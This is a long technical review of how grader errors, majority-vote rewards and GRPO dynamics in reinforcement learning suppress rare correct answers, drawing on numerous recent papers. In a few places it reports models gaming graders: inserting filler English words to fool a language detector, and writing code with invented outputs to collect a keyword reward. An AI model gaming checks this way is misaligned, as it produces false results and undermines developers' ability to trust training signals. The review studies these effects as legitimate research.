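Many grading errors are systematic. A grading program that doesn't treat "0.5" as equal to "1/2" will make that mistake every time, and a test that requires a particular function name will reject every solution that uses another.

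Suppose a grader accepts correct answers of some unusual form with probability $a$, and the group's average reward is $\bar r$. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of these answers has the same sign as $a-\bar r$, so training discourages them whenever $a$ is below $\bar r$.

Random errors can't cause this while $J$ is positive. If a fraction $p$ of answers is correct, the acceptance rate of a correct answer is $1-\rho^-$ and the average reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$, so the difference is $J(1-p)$, which is never negative. When errors depend on an answer's form, the difference can easily be negative, and this becomes more likely as the model improves. The table shows an example in which the grader never changes.

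| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the usual form, always accepted | 20% | 60% |
| Correct answers in an unusual form, accepted half the time | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, always rejected | 70% | 30% |
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Effect on the unusual form | More likely | Less likely |

Early in training, an unusual answer has a higher expected reward than most of what the model writes, so training makes it more likely. Once the model has become good at the usual form, the same answer has a below-average expected reward, so training makes it less likely. In the later column, the grader rejects only 7% of all correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.93. A developer who looked only at error rates would think the grader was excellent.

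In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced both kinds of grading error while training two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract chains of decimal numbers. With a correct grader, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

They then made the grader reject correct answers containing a certain formatting code for displayed equations, the format the models used most when graded properly. The models first stopped using the code, then learned arithmetic almost as well as before. In a more extreme version, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which at the start was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both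 models' accuracy then improved.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false rejections have similar effects to random noise, which is a fair reading of the accuracy results. But the experiments also clearly show training removing correct behavior, since nothing was wrong with the formatting code or with English. The models recovered because the same number can be written in many ways, so they could abandon the rejected form and keep the arithmetic. If a grader rejects an unusual solution method, the model can't earn the reward by writing the method differently. Egashira and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a grader rejects everything from one domain and training makes no progress there.

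False acceptances damaged accuracy far more than false rejections did. Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing code with invented outputs, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Results like this give developers a good reason to prefer strict graders.

Not all lenient graders cause this much trouble. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training with real software tests that let some wrong programs through. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but these programs did not become more common in any of the three model families tested. The lenient tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. So a lenient test may not need tightening if the model can't learn to exploit it.

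### How many real rejections are mistaken

The best evidence on false rejections in actual training data comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues had a model answer more than 250,000 math problems made for reinforcement learning, four times each. A widely used rule-based grader rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two language models then checked the rejected answers independently, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were mistakes. A manual check of 200 of these cases found only one that the grader had correctly rejected.

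The 38.5% is a share of the answers the grader rejected, but the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's answers, which makes the grader sound much worse than it was. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 mistakes are about 9% of the total.

Most of the grader's mistakes came from trivial differences between answers, such as an extra word, a missing space, or an interval written as an inequality. Few involved an unexpected insight. But the grader compared only final answers, so it would also have rejected a correct solution by an original method if the result was in an unfamiliar form.

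Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard questions, sampling eight answers to each, and found that on average about 20% of the answers were correct but marked wrong. By the end of training, this had happened at least once on roughly half of the questions.

These rejections do harm in two ways. First, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers if the grader rejects them all. Early in training, the grader found no correct answer for 50% of questions, while the language-model check found none for 35%. So for about 15% of questions, the model had produced a correct answer that training ignored. Second, when the grader accepts some answers in a group and wrongly rejects others, the model learns to avoid the rejected ones.

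False rejections may also be more common where correct answers are already scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language-model judges without answer keys rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. On a hard problem, a model may produce only one or two correct answers in a group, so a single false rejection would leave at most one for training to reward.

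Xu and colleagues addressed this with a small language model, also called TinyV, that rechecks an answer only when the rule-based grader rejects it. This added about 6% overhead to training. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other. Most of the gain came from a new benchmark of answers that are hard to check, and the models did slightly worse on some of the ordinary benchmarks. Xu and colleagues chose training questions known to produce false rejections, so a developer using a typical dataset should expect a smaller gain. TinyV must also accept some wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues don't report how often.

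Another approach corrects the training update and leaves the grades unchanged. A developer sends about 10% of rejected answers to a second grader, estimates the false-rejection rate, and adjusts the advantages to match. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader rejected certain formats. The method requires little extra grading, but it relies on an average rate, so it doesn't identify which rejected answers deserved a reward.

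Xu, He and colleagues (2026) provide a good counterexample to the idea that learning from rejections is inherently risky. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, they trained models only by discouraging rejected answers, without directly encouraging accepted ones. This raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 across five code, logic and math benchmarks from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for standard GRPO with the same graders. The increase suggests that suppressing answers does not always reduce variety, since a loss of variety should have lowered pass@16.

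The method worked because the rejections were nearly always right. When a language model did the checking, only 4.2% of its rejections were mistaken, about a ninth of the rate in the TinyV data. For code, the method treats any program that fails a public test as wrong. That is reasonable for a programming contest, where the tests check only a program's output, but not for tests like the Pylint one, which rejected working code because of a function's name.

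### When the most common answer becomes the answer key

Some training has no answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a model answer each question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. GRPO then rewards every answer that matches it. This grader always rejects the correct answer when a wrong answer is more common.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 samples. Eighteen share the same wrong answer, ten are correct, and four give other wrong answers. The table compares the advantages under majority vote with those from a true answer key.

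| Answer | Number | Advantage under majority vote | Advantage with a true key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong answer | 18 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Correct answer | 10 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
| Other wrong answers | 4 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

The vote marks all ten correct answers as wrong and 18 of the 22 wrong answers as correct, so $J$ is about −0.82 for this group. Training on this question therefore pushes the model away from the correct answer, and the wrong answer is likely to have a larger majority next time.

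Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer often works. One of the models that Zuo and colleagues trained this way went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Gupta and Joshi report that only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were. When a model is badly confused, its wrong answers tend to be scattered. If all 32 answers are wrong and the most common one appears three times, the vote wrongly rewards those three and correctly rejects the other 29. The method runs into trouble when a model keeps making the same mistake.

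The vote can become less reliable over longer runs. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The model's answers increasingly matched one another, which raised the reward whether or not the model was getting better at math.

Shen and colleagues counted both kinds of error while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 370 of the MATH-500 problems. Out of 118,400 answers, the majority vote rewarded 27,737 wrong ones and rejected only 1,084 correct ones. The second figure can understate the problem of false rejection, because once the model has settled on a wrong answer to a question, it stops producing correct ones that could be rejected.

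The damage shows more clearly in the share of questions the model can still answer at least once in 32 attempts. That share was 67.0% after majority-vote training and 91.6% when the same model was trained on true answers. On 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the figures were 50% and 95%. But the effect varies a good deal by model. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, the figures were almost the same, 93.0% and 93.2%.

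### Problems that got worse during training

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through majority-vote training. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, with problems from MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. For each problem, the model generated 64 answers to vote on, and 32 of those went into the update.

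Lin and colleagues' main result combines the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. By the end of training, 21.6% of problems had "degraded" and 0.7% had been "learned". The models could solve another 44.5% both before and after training. They argue that the gains usually credited to this kind of training are mostly an illusion, since degraded problems outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1.

The models differed enormously on MATH-500.

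| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The combined 21.6% is therefore a poor guide to a typical model. About 78% of the degraded cases come from Llama on MATH-500. Without that combination, the share falls to about 7%, still well above the roughly 1% that were learned. The paper describes the 21.6% as a share of initially solvable problems, but the per-model figures add up to 21.6% only if it is a share of all problems.

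The definitions also make the comparison lopsided. A problem counts as degraded if at least half of the model's answers were correct at the start and that share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. A drop from 75% to 54% therefore counts, even though the model still usually gets the problem right. To count as learned, a problem has to start below 15% and reach at least 50%, so going from 20% to 100% doesn't qualify. The starting point is also an average over the first three checkpoints, which leaves out very early progress. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, yet by this definition it learned only 0.4% of the problems.

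Most of the recorded declines were much larger than the minimum. For Llama on MATH-500, the average degraded problem lost 63 percentage points. But the figures for individual problems don't fit the reported overall accuracy. Given the size of each category, its average change, and the highest final accuracy that the definitions allow, Llama could have ended with at most about 31% of its answers correct, but the paper reports 52.1%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives at most 72%, against a reported 81.0%. The 53.8% and 13.8% figures are therefore doubtful, as is the 31-to-1 ratio.

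The explanation of how correct answers disappear is easier to believe, since it follows from how the vote works. Lin and colleagues found an early period, which they call the "extinction window", when the majority answer to a problem keeps changing and the correct answer sometimes wins. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the beginning of training and almost none in the last third. Correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the votes were still unstable and 3.3% afterwards.

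The period is so brief because the right answer's chance of winning the vote falls much faster than its share of the samples. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40%, the right answer still wins about three in ten votes of 64 samples, and each win pushes the model back toward it. If the shares drift to 56% and 31%, the right answer wins only about one vote in a hundred. Nearly every update then reinforces the wrong answer, until the model gives it almost every time. At that point the advantages are close to zero, so further training barely moves the model in either direction.

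Lin and colleagues found that problems rarely recovered from this point. The risk was greatest for models that started with 30% to 70% accuracy. Weaker models seldom give the correct answer often enough for it to compete, and stronger models' majority answers are usually right from the start. The period lasted about the first third of training on MATH-500 and was shorter on the harder AIME problems. By the time a developer sees overall accuracy fall, it may be too late to save many of the correct answers.

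### Protecting minority answers without rewarding mistakes

Lin and colleagues propose three changes, which they call TTRL-Guard. The first gives less weight to problems whose majority answer keeps changing. The second adds a small reward, while the majority answer is still changing, for any other answer given by at least a quarter of the samples. In the 32-sample example, the correct answer would qualify with ten samples but not with seven. The third skips about 70% of the updates on problems where several answers once competed and one has since become dominant, in case the dominant answer is wrong.

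Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, average accuracy across the four sets of problems rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5 and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3. Including milder declines, the share of MATH-500 problems that got worse for Llama fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, though these figures come from the same doubtful analysis. Much of the gain in accuracy came from the small rewards, which alone raised the three averages to 27.6%, 44.1% and 59.5%.

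But the rule for small rewards can't distinguish a correct minority answer from a popular mistake. Accuracy fell when Lin and colleagues raised the weight of these rewards above a modest level.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, studied problems with several correct solutions, such as finding all the causal diagrams that fit a set of observations. Majority-vote training brought Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on these problems to 99.97%, but the model found only 36.9% of the valid solutions. When training rewarded the two most common answers to encourage more solutions, accuracy fell to 19.0%, and with the top three it fell to 1.3%. These tests also gave larger rewards to rarer answers, which probably made the drop worse. In a third task, on logical expressions, rewarding two answers lowered accuracy less, from 81.8% to 66.3%, and raised the share of solutions found from 31.0% to 35.4%.

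Zhang and colleagues have the model check each distinct answer eight times, working backwards from the answer to the conditions of the problem, instead of treating popularity as evidence of correctness. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong. An answer that passes five or six earns a partial reward and is checked again later. Only answers counted as correct get an extra reward for being rare. On the causal diagrams, the model kept 93.8% accuracy and found 45.9% of the solutions. When rare answers could earn the extra reward without passing, accuracy dropped to 59.6%.

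Across the three tasks, the checks added about 23% to training time. They also depend on the model being better at checking answers than at producing them, which is plausible for causal diagrams but less so for a long proof. On a separate set of math questions with several answers, the method found 44.3% of the solutions, more than majority vote (34.4%) but fewer than the model had found before any training.

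In *TRUER*, Shen and colleagues use a separate checker, trained on a small number of problems with known answers. The training puts extra weight on wrong majorities and correct minorities, the cases that voting gets wrong. The checker evaluates the most common answer first and, if it rejects that one, the second most common. If it accepts neither, every answer gets a reward of zero and GRPO makes no reward-based update for that question. In the 32-sample example, a good checker would reject the answer with 18 votes and accept the one with 10.

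The method beat majority vote in all nine combinations of model, checker and problem set that Shen and colleagues tried. The gains ranged from under one percentage point to much larger ones for Llama. In the one combination they repeated with three random seeds, the average gain was 4.6 points. The quality of the checker matters. In one test, the model scored 19.0% with an untrained checker, compared with 20.2% with majority vote.

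The checker also rejects correct answers. For Llama on MATH-500, it reduced rewarded wrong answers from 27,737 to 2,208, but false rejections rose from 1,084 to 2,383. This is probably a good trade, partly because the model was producing more correct answers by then and partly because a rejection does no direct harm when the whole group gets zero. However, a correct answer that is only the third most common still can't be rewarded, because the checker never evaluates it.

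Independent evidence can work better where it is available. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if a computer-checked proof supports it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained on true answers. They also cite a study in which obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

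## Why rare correct answers fade even when the grader is right

Rare correct answers also fade in training runs where the grader makes no mistakes. In theory, this shouldn't happen in the many runs that train the model to maximize average reward with a KL penalty, because the optimum of that objective makes every correct answer at least as likely as it was before training.

### What the ideal result looks like

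In the earlier example of a common right answer at 30% and a rare one at 3%, the optimum with a perfect grader kept their ten-to-one ratio. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as the penalty weakens, this optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one. In the example, the common answer would end at 91% and the rare one at 9%.

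If the grader is sound and training reaches this optimum, pass@k cannot fall on any question. So if pass@k does fall, training must not have reached the optimum.

Without the penalty, the objective scores all right answers equally. A model that always gives the common answer earns an average reward of 1, and so does the filtered model. Some developers leave the penalty out, as Fan and colleagues did for their voice agent. Whether the model keeps the rare answer then depends on the path training takes.

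### Rewards go to the answers that turn up

An answer can earn a reward only if it appears in the group of samples being graded. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time is missing from about 85% of groups of 16 samples ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$).

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proved this as a theorem in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. In their model, a developer draws one batch of answers from the base model and gives the right ones a reward of 1. Every other answer gets a reward of 0, including right answers that weren't drawn. Training then finds the optimum for those rewards.

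Gai and colleagues prove that the more likely a right answer is at the start, the more likely it is to gain probability, which they call selection bias. With 16 samples, an answer at 30% is almost certain to appear, one at 3% appears 39% of the time, and one at 1% appears 15% of the time. Training treats a right answer that doesn't appear the same as one the grader rejected. With $\beta = 0.5$, a 3% answer that doesn't appear would fall to 1%, the same drop as from the false rejection.

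Gai and colleagues' other result, reinforcement bias, applies when every correct answer has been rewarded. Each answer's probability then rises in proportion to its starting value. In the example, the common answer gains 41 percentage points and the rare one gains 4. They describe this as amplifying the model's existing preferences, but the common answer is still ten times as likely as the rare one. In their theory, only selection bias lowers the rare answer's probability relative to the common one's.

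The single batch is also a simplification. GRPO draws new samples at every step, so an answer missing from one group may appear in the next. Over many groups, a rare answer receives rewards in proportion to how often the model writes it, but that isn't enough to stop it from becoming rarer.

### Why a proportional share isn't enough

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified model with a perfect grader and no sampling noise. Each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If training follows the gradient of average reward, with no penalty, the ratio between any two answers changes as

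$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Two right answers have the same advantage $a$, so the right-hand side becomes $(p_i - p_j)\,a$. That is positive whenever $i$ is the more common answer and the model still makes some mistakes. The common answer pulls ahead because the model writes it more often and so reinforces it more often.

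The table applies this equation to the example. It assumes that the 67% made up of wrong answers is spread over many different ones, each too rare for the update to change its score much.

| Overall accuracy | Common right answer | Rare right answer | Rare right answer if the ratio had held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (start) | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
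| 99% | 98.95% | 0.05% | 9.0% |

The rare answer loses probability from the first step, even though the grader accepts it every time. By the end, it is about 2,000 times less likely than the common answer.

Sinha and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a grid with two endpoints that carry the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, then went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for varied choices. Something similar could happen to an answer that a model can reach by only a few different lines of reasoning.

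They argue that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is unavoidable, with or without a KL penalty. Both claims are too strong when the answers are equally correct. The advantage shrinks as the model's accuracy improves, so the ratio in the table ends up growing only about in proportion to training time. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and Dymetman's optimum keeps the ratio at ten to one, so a strong enough penalty protects the rare answer.

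Strong KL penalties also limit accuracy, and weak ones may do little to protect rare correct answers. A language model can't represent every possible distribution, so training selects among imperfect ones. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them right, where the filtered model would give the right ones 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect candidate nearly matches this but puts 7% on wrong outputs. Another puts 88% on a single right output and only 2% on wrong ones. In this example, the concentrated candidate scores higher on the KL-penalized objective once $\beta$ drops below about 0.064. Modecrua and colleagues used values as low as 0.04 for their airline agent, although GRPO rescales rewards, so the two settings aren't strictly comparable.

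### The dispute over sharpening

Sharpening shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. In its purest form, it raises every answer's probability to some power above 1 and rescales. With a power of 2, a wrong answer at 40% goes from twice as likely as a right answer at 20% to four times as likely. So pure sharpening makes a model worse wherever its most likely answer is wrong. Few people think RLVR with a good answer key does only pure sharpening, but there is dispute over the weaker claim that it only moves probability among answers the base model could already produce.

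Discussions of this effect usually start with Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared base models with their trained versions while varying $k$, the number of attempts per problem. The trained models do better with one attempt, but the base models catch up when both get many. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that RLVR can shrink the set of problems a model can solve.

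Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%, so the pass@k curves of the base and trained models cross.

But losing a method doesn't always lower pass@k. In the simplified model's table, pass@k on that question only rises, because the gain from the common answer is larger than the loss from the rare one. Pass@k falls only on problems that the remaining methods can't solve, so it underestimates how much variety a model has lost.

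#### Coverage that shrinks

Nguyen and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 math problems, then tested them on four benchmarks. Training raised pass@1 in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but at the largest number of attempts they tried, the trained models scored below their base models in 10 of the 12. Some drops were trivial, such as from 95.6% to 95.0% on MATH-500. The largest was for Llama on AIME 2025, from 48.2% to 25.3%, or about seven of the 30 problems.

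Their explanation is that problems interfere with one another. A small update on answer $y$ to problem $x$ also changes the probability of answer $y'$ to a different problem $x'$, by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,K\,A(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(x,y)$ is the advantage of the answer being trained, and $K$ measures how far the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. When $K$ is negative, rewarding one answer makes the other less likely. Nguyen and colleagues saved correct solutions from the base model and checked them throughout training. On average the solutions became less and less likely. Problems that the model already solved often supplied most of the rewards, while those it rarely solved supplied few and lost ground.

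In the clearest case, models lost a whole method of solving problems. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. At the start, ordinary language had the better success rate on the training problems, while code did better on Minerva, one of the test sets. As training went on, the models gradually stopped writing code and got worse at the Minerva problems they had been solving that way. Code was only the less successful method on the training problems; the grader never rejected an answer for using it.

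Even so, the smaller Qwen model improved by the usual measure, pass@1, which rose from 16.8% to 24.0% on Minerva. Its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, draws a much firmer conclusion from a much smaller test, saying that RL "sharpens" and "does not expand". Verma compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of training on 30 math problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop in pass@64 is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19, and could easily be luck. Verma also notes that the ten problems the base model never solved stayed unsolved. This is better evidence, but it covers only ten problems and one training recipe. Verma acknowledges the small sample but still used the result to cancel a planned longer run.

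#### Probability that moves toward right answers

In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) found no such shrinkage in a 100-step run with Qwen3-0.6B, even though they used no KL penalty. They also found a reason studies of this question often disagree.

The training prompt included an empty thinking block, which discourages the model from reasoning at length. With this format, pass@256 on 250 of the harder MATH problems rose from 89.6% to 92.8% after training. When both models could think normally, the untrained model reached 92.8% and the trained model 93.2%, which suggests that most of the earlier gain was not new ability. Pass@1 still rose, from 61.4% to 68.6%.

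The format mattered even more when a solution counted only if a judge model also accepted its reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) had used this stricter test to argue that RLVR brings lasting gains. Lin and colleagues measured how often the model produced at least one valid solution in 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems.

| Prompt format | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking block | 16% | 52% |
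| Normal thinking | 50% | 60% |

In the first row, training seems to have more than tripled what the model can do. In the second, the gain is five problems out of 50, too few to rule out chance. Studies will therefore tend to find new abilities only when they give the base model an unsuitable prompt.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the gains were pure sharpening, using 121 problems where the untrained model's most common answer was wrong but the right answer appeared at least once in 32 samples. Pure sharpening would have made the wrong answers more common. Instead, accuracy on these problems rose by 49.9 percentage points, and the share of samples giving the originally most common wrong answer fell from 28% to 11%. So training with a correct answer key can make many correct minority answers more common. This result comes from a single run of a very small model, and it doesn't show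 what happened to rare methods of reaching the same right answer.

Training length may explain part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues stopped at step 100, but in the run that Nguyen and colleagues plotted in detail, pass@256 didn't drop below the base model's until about step 300, and it kept falling after that.

#### Longer training

There is also evidence that more training doesn't always mean more sharpening. Lin and colleagues cite ProRL, by Liu and colleagues (2025), as reporting sustained pass@k gains from prolonged training in several domains. Verma describes the recipe as using more steps, a wide range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. A reset replaces the reference with a more recent version of the model, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to where it started. Because ProRL changed several things at once, its gains can't be credited to longer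 training alone.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues blame shrinking coverage on too little RL training and on models that were over-specialized before RL began. Verma cancelled the longer run for the opposite reason.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. If a base model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it may not be zero, so a skeptic can always say the model could already produce the answer. For someone using the model, though, going from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in ten is effectively a new ability. Pass@k can show that training has made a solution practical to find, but not that the base model had no chance of finding it.

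### Paying more for rare successes

Researchers have proposed several ways to change the update so that rare successes count for more. Some favor rare answers to the same question, and others favor questions the model seldom gets right.

He et al. (2025) proposed an "unlikeliness reward", which ranks the correct answers in a group by how likely the model was to write them and gives a lower reward to the more likely ones. Gai et al. tested it and found that it helped on some tasks but not on mathematical reasoning.

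Their own method, differential smoothing, adds a bonus of $-\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$ to the reward of each right answer, where $\gamma$ sets its size. The less likely the answer, the larger the bonus. Putting this into the formula for the KL optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_2)}\right)^{1-\gamma/\beta}$$

for two right answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. If $\gamma$ is half of $\beta$, a ratio of ten to one becomes about three to one, and if they are equal, both answers become equally likely. Wrong answers get the opposite adjustment, which penalizes unlikely mistakes more heavily. In practice, Gai and colleagues apply both adjustments to GRPO's advantages and use the current model's probabilities.

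Differential smoothing raised pass@1 on math benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over GRPO, and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. In one comparison with the base model, GRPO was ahead up to 2,048 attempts, then fell behind, and was 3.8 points lower at 8,192. With the same number of attempts, differential smoothing was still 1.6 points ahead of the base model.

Sinha and colleagues use a method they call inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its share of the group. This cancels the advantage of being common, so in theory the model ends up giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Two equally good answers would become equally likely, whatever their starting probabilities. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers that the trained model could find.

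| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are very large, but they depend on the settings. The 43.9% came from groups of 16 with a floor of 0.2 on the estimated share, which stops very rare answers from getting enormous rewards. With groups of 32 and the same floor, the figure was 25.6%. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a diagram and hard for a proof. It also makes false acceptances more dangerous, because a rare wrong answer that the grader accepts gets a larger reward than a common right one.

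*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) sorts correct written solutions into clusters and gives small clusters more credit than GRPO does. A program checks each solution for 27 cues, such as a square root, a modulo sign or the words "Case 1", and groups solutions with similar cues. If a group of answers contains clusters of four, two and one correct solutions, GRPO gives them 57%, 29% and 14% of the positive credit. The paper's basic formula changes this to 38%, 33% and 29%. The actual shift was smaller, partly because the method limits how much any solution's credit can change.

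The method improved results on AIME for two models, mostly when they were allowed many attempts. Sorting solutions by cues added only about 6% to training time, while sorting them with a language model added 62%. But cues are a crude way to tell approaches apart, since two quite different arguments can both contain a square root. On math questions from Humanity's Last Exam, sorting with a language model did better than sorting by cues, and both did better than GRPO.

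#### Favoring hard questions

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that leaves competing answers alone and changes how much each question counts. Ordinary training maximizes $p$, the chance of a right answer, averaged over questions. Maximum likelihood training maximizes the average of $\log p$. The connection with pass@k comes from the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

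where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. Maximizing $\log p$ therefore improves pass@k for every $k$ at once, with less weight on larger values. Ordinary training keeps only the first term, which is pass@1. The next table gives the weight that each objective puts on improving a question.

| Current success rate | Average reward | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
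| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO puts as much weight on a question the model almost always gets right as on one it almost always gets wrong, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small in both cases. The new method divides by the average reward instead, which is a one-line change. With 16 samples, it only approximates the weights in the last column, and a question the model gets right 1% of the time gets a weight of about 14.

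After 1,000 training steps on two Qwen3 base models, the new method had higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight settings. With a perfect checker to pick out the right answers, it matched GRPO's repeated-sampling results using 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples. In a separate test, a much smaller model trained for up to 50 passes over one set of school math problems. GRPO's pass@k fell far below the base model's, while the new method's stayed above it for much of the run.

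Nguyen and colleagues also favor hard questions, training only on problems where the model's most probable response is wrong. They reverse the direction of the KL penalty as well. The usual penalty is small when the model stops giving an answer that was already rare. The reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi)$, becomes very large if the model nearly stops giving an answer that the base model gave. At the largest numbers of attempts, their method beat GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark and beat the base model in nine. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's in seven of the 12, but never by more than about two points.

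Methods that favor hard questions don't necessarily help a rare correct answer to an easy question. For example, a group of 16 samples might contain seven copies of a common right answer, one rare right answer and eight wrong ones.

| Method | Rare answer's share of the positive credit |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 12.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | 12.5% |
| Inverse probability scaling, with a floor of 0.2 | 35% |
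| Rarity-aware credit, basic formula | 40% |

Maximum likelihood training treats all correct answers to a question alike, so a rare one does no better relative to the other correct answers than it does under GRPO. Maximum likelihood training can still preserve an unusual method if that method is the only one that works on some hard question in the training set.

None of these methods can reward a rare answer that never turns up in the samples.

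### When concentration does no harm

Someone who asks a model to solve an equation wants one right answer and will probably sample once. For that person, a model that is right 90% of the time using one method is better than one that is right 60% of the time using five. Nguyen and colleagues found that GRPO improved pass@1 in every setting they tested, and most users would notice that gain more than the loss at 256 attempts.

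High pass@k is also of little use without a way to recognize the right answer. A programmer with a good test suite can generate 64 programs and keep the one that works, but a patient who can't get further tests is better off with one good diagnosis than with 64 different ones.

Encouraging variety can reduce accuracy. Gai and colleagues tested a bonus for spreading probability over more answers, right or wrong, on four kinds of problem. Pass@8 fell by 9.0% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 distinct solutions and by 6.0% on math problems with an average of 3.7. On two versions of Countdown, an arithmetic game, it rose by 1.0% with an average of 6.5 solutions and by 3.4% with an average of 15.7. Four tasks are not many, but the pattern makes sense because when a problem has only one right answer, the extra variety consists mostly of wrong ones.

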